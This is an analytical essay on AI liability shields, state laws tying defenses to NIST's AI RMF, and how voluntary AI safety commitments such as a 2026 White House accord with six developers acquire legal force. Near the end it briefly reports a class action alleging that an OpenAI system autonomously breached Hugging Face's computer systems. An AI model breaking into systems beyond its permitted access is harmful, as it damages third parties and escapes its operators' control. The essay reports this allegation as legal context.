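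The original idea has spread to other states. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom was looking for lawmakers elsewhere to introduce certification bills. An Ohio bill would have the attorney general license verification organizations much like those in the California law.

### Defenses tied to NIST

Colorado and Texas both passed laws that gave firms a defense for following the AI RMF or a comparable framework. Neither defense was designed for an injured person's negligence suit.

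Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment caused by an AI system. According to *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, the act's duty falls on organizations that use AI to help make important decisions in areas such as lending, hiring and housing. The act combined two of the legal effects above. Firms that carried out its specific duties gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Firms that found and fixed a violation could also raise an affirmative defense if they otherwise complied with the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework.

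Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and the defense applied only in those enforcement actions. An injured person suing for negligence would have relied on ordinary tort law, where the framework was only evidence. Colorado's legislature repealed and replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect, so no court applied the defense. Fryc notes that a state working group had already removed the references to outside standards from its own proposed revision.

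Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, still has a defense of this kind. It protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided the firm substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework. The defense appears in the act's provisions on civil penalties, which only the attorney general can seek, and private citizens cannot sue under the act. Following NIST's profile could therefore spare a Texas firm a state penalty, but the act would not defeat a negligence claim by someone injured by the firm's product.

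Bills introduced in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would go further by protecting firms from product liability suits. All were pending when Fryc surveyed them in 2026, before Colorado's repeal. To qualify for protection, a developer would have to test and audit its system in line with industry best practices. It would also have to give the attorney general a data sheet on the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and red-teaming results (red-teaming is deliberately trying to make the system fail). A deployer, the firm that puts the system to use, would need only a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards.

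The requirements for developers are better than a bare reference to NIST because they require evidence about a particular system. But a court would still have to decide what "industry best practices" are, which is close to the question it would face in a negligence case. The lighter requirement for deployers is harder to justify, since a deployer may be the first to see that a system is failing in its particular setting. A New York bill on automated decisions, S 1169, deals with part of the problem by letting the attorney general designate which standards qualify, whereas most bills leave that to the courts.

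The most useful precedent for a shield against private suits is Ohio's 2018 data security law. PubKGroup's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* calls it the first American law to give businesses this kind of incentive. A company sued in tort over a data breach has an affirmative defense if it maintained a written cybersecurity program with administrative, technical and physical safeguards. The program must reasonably conform to a recognized framework, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. Connecticut followed in 2021 with a narrower law that shields compliant companies only from punitive damages.

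Ohio's law shows that a legislature can base a defense to private claims on a voluntary framework, but a similar shield for AI would be harder to design. Ohio's law covers one kind of harm, and several of the frameworks it accepts list particular security controls that an expert can check. An AI shield might have to cover harms ranging from car crashes to suicides, under much less specific frameworks.

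### Would a shield make AI safer?

The case for a shield is partly about predictability. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported an argument by Andrew Freedman of Fathom that a developer could face a negligence suit years after building a model for self-driving cars, and a jury would have to judge what the developer did and failed to do a decade earlier to foresee the risk. Freedman thinks this is a poor way to create good industry practices and that certification would tell firms in advance what they have to do.

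Critics reply that firms would learn how to get certified, which may differ from learning how to be safe. The California Senate Judiciary Committee predicted a "check-the-box" approach in which developers, once certified, would have little financial reason to look for new dangers. The March 2025 bill tried to prevent this by requiring certifiers to specify which technical updates would need a new certificate. That would help when a model changes, but an unchanged model can also become more dangerous as people find new ways to use it.

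The committee also expected certifiers to lower their standards to attract clients. Ball says that his scheme has safeguards against this. Sam Liccardo, a California congressman, proposes a different answer in *AI doesn't need a regulator, it needs a referee*. A federal center would define the best safety practices for each type of risk and identify which leading models are safest. The developers of those models would get relief from liability. Because the benefit goes to the safest competitors, firms would have a reason to keep improving. This seems better than a fixed threshold, but if every leading model is dangerous in the same way, the safest may still not be safe enough.

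Neither answer compensates people whom a certified system injures. Under Ball's proposal, they could still sue the customer who misused the model, but that customer may be anonymous or have no money. A fairer bargain might resemble state workers' compensation programs, which protect employers from most injury suits and, in return, pay injured workers without requiring proof of fault. The original SB 813 gave firms similar protection but offered victims nothing in exchange.

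Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers receive much of the profit from advanced AI while imposing some of the risk on everyone else. Making them pay for the harm they cause, he argues, would give them a reason to find and take every precaution worth its cost, including ones no regulator had thought of. An essay from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, adds that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is, because it assigns costs after someone has been hurt. A shield would remove much of that advantage, because someone would have to decide beforehand which precautions are enough.

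A liability shield's effect on precautions depends on its strength. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would remove a 1 percent chance of $500 million in harm. The expected harm is $5 million, so the precaution is justified under Judge Hand's formula. Let *q* be the chance that the developer would have to pay if it skipped the precaution and the harm occurred. Taking the precaution saves the developer money only if *q* × $5 million exceeds $1 million, so *q* must be above 20 percent. A weak presumption that lowered *q* from 60 to 40 percent would not change the decision, but a certificate that barred nearly all claims would make it cheaper to skip the precaution, unless the precaution was required for certification.

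That exception is the best argument for a shield. Lawsuits over AI may be so hard to win that *q* is only 10 percent even without a shield, in which case the developer would not take the precaution under negligence law either. If the certifier required the precaution, the developer might pay for it to gain protection against all the other claims it could face. So a shield can improve on negligence law for dangers that a standard addresses well, but it weakens the incentive to deal with dangers that the standard misses, and there are probably many of those because AI is so new.

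Weil would strengthen weak lawsuits. He favors strict liability for the most dangerous AI activities. He also points out that a catastrophe could cost more than any developer or insurer could pay, so the threat of having to pay compensation would not deter developers enough. He therefore wants courts to award punitive damages in smaller cases where the same failure could easily have caused a disaster, even if nobody acted maliciously. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

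Weil's position conflicts directly with Marchant's. In Avraham's reading, Marchant would have compliance almost always block punitive damages. For an ordinary product, that protection is modest because victims still receive compensation. Extending it to the most powerful AI systems would remove the punitive damages Weil relies on to address the largest risks. Some developers want protection from liability for those risks in particular. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reports OpenAI's support for one such bill, Illinois SB 3444. On Weil's argument, a shield is hardest to defend for catastrophic harm, and a state that wanted one anyway should at least require enough insurance to pay the victims of smaller accidents.

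## When a voluntary standard becomes binding

Hardening, the process by which a voluntary standard acquires legal consequences, usually happens gradually. Some laws shield firms from liability if they follow a voluntary standard, while others penalize firms that ignore a standard or break a promise to follow it.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, sets out three dimensions for measuring those degrees. The paper covers agreements between countries, but the dimensions fit rules for companies too. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the people it addresses. Precision is how clearly it tells them what to do. Delegation is how much authority a third party, such as a court or an agency, has to interpret the rule and enforce it.

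A rule can be high on one dimension and low on another. Wi-Fi specifications are extremely precise, but no general law makes manufacturers follow them. "Reasonable care" is very vague, but it is hard law because people are legally required to take it and courts can decide what it means in each case. The AI RMF is low on all three dimensions. Making it mandatory would have little effect unless someone also had the authority to decide what counts as following it.

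Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, dispute the usual view that soft law and hard law work together. When parties disagree about who should gain and who should lose, they argue, one side may use soft law to undermine a hard rule it dislikes. Within a country, a voluntary commitment can have a similar effect by relieving the pressure to pass a statute.

### Four routes to legal force

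A legislature can require firms to use a standard. Montana passed a narrow law of this kind, SB 212, in 2025. Fryc describes it as requiring companies that deploy AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that considers outside standards. Because the framework only has to consider those standards, a company could read NIST's advice and reject much of it. The act also sets no specific penalty for ignoring this duty, so it adds some obligation but very little precision or delegation.

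Bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, would go further. Fryc lists proposals in Illinois, Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska that would require developers to implement a framework incorporating outside standards. The bills refer to "industry-consensus best practices" without naming NIST or ISO. That wording will not go out of date, but someone will have to work out what the consensus is.

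A second route is disclosure, which California chose in its frontier AI act, SB 53. The act took effect in January 2026, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. The developer does not have to adopt any particular standard, but it must comply with the framework it publishes. If it writes that it follows part of the AI RMF and then does not, the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

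SB 53 therefore lets the company choose its promises but requires it to keep them. The penalty is small for firms of this size, at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a single violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to disclose how they "handle" outside standards. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

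Consumer protection law covers promises that no AI statute requires, but the FTC ordinarily cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order, and the company can be fined for violating it. Facebook agreed to an FTC order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order.

State laws sometimes let private citizens bring similar claims. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed an activist to sue Nike over statements defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court reasoned that the statements were factual claims about Nike's own business, aimed at customers. California voters later limited such suits to people who had lost money or property. Someone suing an AI company over a safety pledge would therefore probably have to show that the pledge helped persuade them to pay for the product.

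These laws are much less effective when a company openly withdraws a promise. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford recounts how in 2025 Google dropped its commitment not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, citing competition and geopolitics. Customers could see that the policy had changed, so a deception claim about Google's later conduct would be weak.

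Contracts are the remaining route, and they can give a voluntary standard strong legal force. If a firm breaks a contractual promise to follow the standard, the other party can sue for damages or end the contract. If the customer is the federal government, a firm that knowingly makes a false claim about its compliance can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties, under the False Claims Act. Whistleblowers can start these cases and keep part of the money.

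NIST's Special Publication 800-171 lists security requirements for protecting sensitive government information, and the Defense Department writes them into contracts. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. An agency could write the AI RMF into contracts too, but it would first have to turn the framework into requirements that an inspector can check.

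### Scoring the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed a two-page accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into computer systems
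- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the accord allows that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding." House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce them. When asked about misuse of the models, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could respond, but he did not mention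 the FTC.

The White House's AI task force then adopted a charter, on October 15, that started a 120-day period for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on subjects including the control of models and accountability for them. On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists December 31 as the deadline for forming an internal safety team, hiring an outside auditor and announcing a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027.

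| Dimension | Accord as signed in September | With the dates added in December |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low: a public promise with no legal penalty | Low: the promise now has dates, but still no penalty |
| Precision | Low: four kinds of oversight, with no deadlines or thresholds | Low to moderate: clear deadlines, but little detail about the work itself |
| Delegation | Very low: outside auditors report to the company's board | Very low: a task force follows progress but has no stated power to punish |

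The dates improve precision the most. In January it should be possible to say whether each company has hired an auditor on time. Under the September text, nobody could have said a company was late. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards are also internal, so a company could meet the January deadline with standards that require very little.

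The board review has the least firm deadline. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by January 31.

The obligation score would stay the same even if the companies met every deadline. Precision would rise further if they published detailed standards, since outsiders could then compare them. Delegation would rise only a little once auditors started work, because each company chooses its own auditor. A delegation score much above "low" would require an outsider who could reject a company's standards or penalize the company for missing them.

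In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes much the same criticism. He objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favorable. Londono (2026) sees the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step," though one that leaves questions open. Both can be right, since a first step toward a standard may still constrain nobody. Even with the December dates, Wheeler's is the better description of the accord today.

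### Whether breaking the accord would be illegal

Legal scholars do not yet seem to have published a detailed analysis of this question, and no court has answered it. Under general deception law, the clearest violation would be a false statement of fact, such as a company telling customers in January that an outside auditor was checking its models when it had hired nobody. A company that hired its auditor late, in March, would have broken its promise, but the delay alone would not show that it had misled anyone when it made the promise in September. A company that hired an auditor on time but gave it almost nothing to examine could argue that the accord never defined an audit.

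The accord, a federal pledge with no penalty, could also become enforceable through California's SB 53. If a company covered by that law signs the accord and writes its commitments into its published safety framework, the state attorney general could penalize it for breaking them. The company could avoid this by leaving the pledge out, although the framework must address outside assessments and industry best practices.

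A negligence claim would depend less on the promise than on what other companies do. Wildeford notes that a voluntary commitment can grow into an industry custom. If all six companies hire auditors, a plaintiff could cite that practice against a developer that doesn't, even one that never signed the commitment. A claim based on the promise itself would be harder, because courts usually ask whether the defendant's undertaking increased the danger or led someone to rely on it.

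A pending case shows how plaintiffs may combine these sources of law. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over its AI's breach of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The plaintiffs allege a violation of California's computer fraud law and also use SB 53 to argue that the AI's autonomy is no defense. They cannot collect SB 53's penalties, but a court's view of that argument could matter beyond this case.

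### Do successful standards naturally harden?

Wildeford thinks voluntary commitments are a normal stage on the way to regulation. Individual companies write policies, governments and industry agree on broader goals, the workable practices become customary, and legislators make them compulsory if too few firms follow them. In Wildeford's main example, aviation, airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations, and those practices later became the basis for federal rules.

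Congress passed the first major federal law on aviation safety in 1926, at the industry's request, when the United States had hardly any scheduled passenger service. Voluntary standards and binding rules then developed side by side for decades.

SB 53 is better evidence for Wildeford's view. By February 2025, several leading developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, had voluntarily published safety frameworks. Later that year, California made publication compulsory for the largest developers, but left most of the frameworks' content to them.

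Other standards and pledges stayed voluntary or were dropped. Colorado repealed its AI Act before the act's references to NIST could take effect, and Google abandoned its weapons pledge. Wi-Fi certification has succeeded for more than two decades without becoming a general legal requirement. Fryc's claim that the NIST and ISO frameworks are becoming "de facto legal requirements" is therefore too strong. The California and New York laws require disclosure, Montana's requires consideration, and Texas offers a legal defense for compliance but does not require it.

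Nobody appears to have followed a large group of voluntary standards over time and counted how many became binding. Without such a count, people can easily overestimate how common hardening is, because they remember the standards that became law. Whether a standard becomes binding seems to depend at least as much on politics as on the standard's success. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes. If the accord reduces demand for a statute, it will fit Shaffer and Pollack's account better than Wildeford's.

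### Does the threat of hardening discourage commitments?

A company that expects a court or an agency to enforce its promises has a reason to promise less. Courts have taken this concern seriously. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who had slipped in a store sued, relying partly on Wal-Mart's own safety manual. The Indiana Supreme Court held that the trial judge was wrong to tell jurors to treat the manual as evidence of what Wal-Mart considered ordinary care. The court reasoned that a company may choose to do more than the law requires, and that the law should encourage good practices without turning each one into a duty.

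That is a judge's prediction about incentives, but Shaffer and Pollack give an example from international trade in which behavior did change. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a United Nations body, writes food standards that countries were once free to ignore. In 1995 those standards gained legal weight under a new trade agreement, because a country that followed them was presumed to have met its obligations. That July, Codex members approved standards for growth hormones in beef by only 33 votes to 29. Members fought harder over standards once losing a vote could hurt them in a trade dispute. They still kept writing standards, so giving standards legal weight can make agreement more difficult without preventing it.

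There seems to be no comparable study of AI companies. The accord is weak evidence against the strongest version of the worry, since six companies signed it even though it mentions future legislation. They may have signed because it was vague or because they hoped to avoid something stricter. SB 53 also limits how far large developers can retreat from making promises, because the law requires them to publish a framework, though they can still word it cautiously.

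The effect is therefore more likely to appear in how precise commitments are than in how many companies make them. A promise to "assess serious risks" is much safer for a company than a promise to run a named test before every release. Researchers could check this by comparing the frameworks that developers published before SB 53 with later versions, counting the specific tests, thresholds and deadlines in each. If those details disappeared when the penalties took effect, the law would have made the companies' promises easier to enforce but reduced the value of enforcing them.
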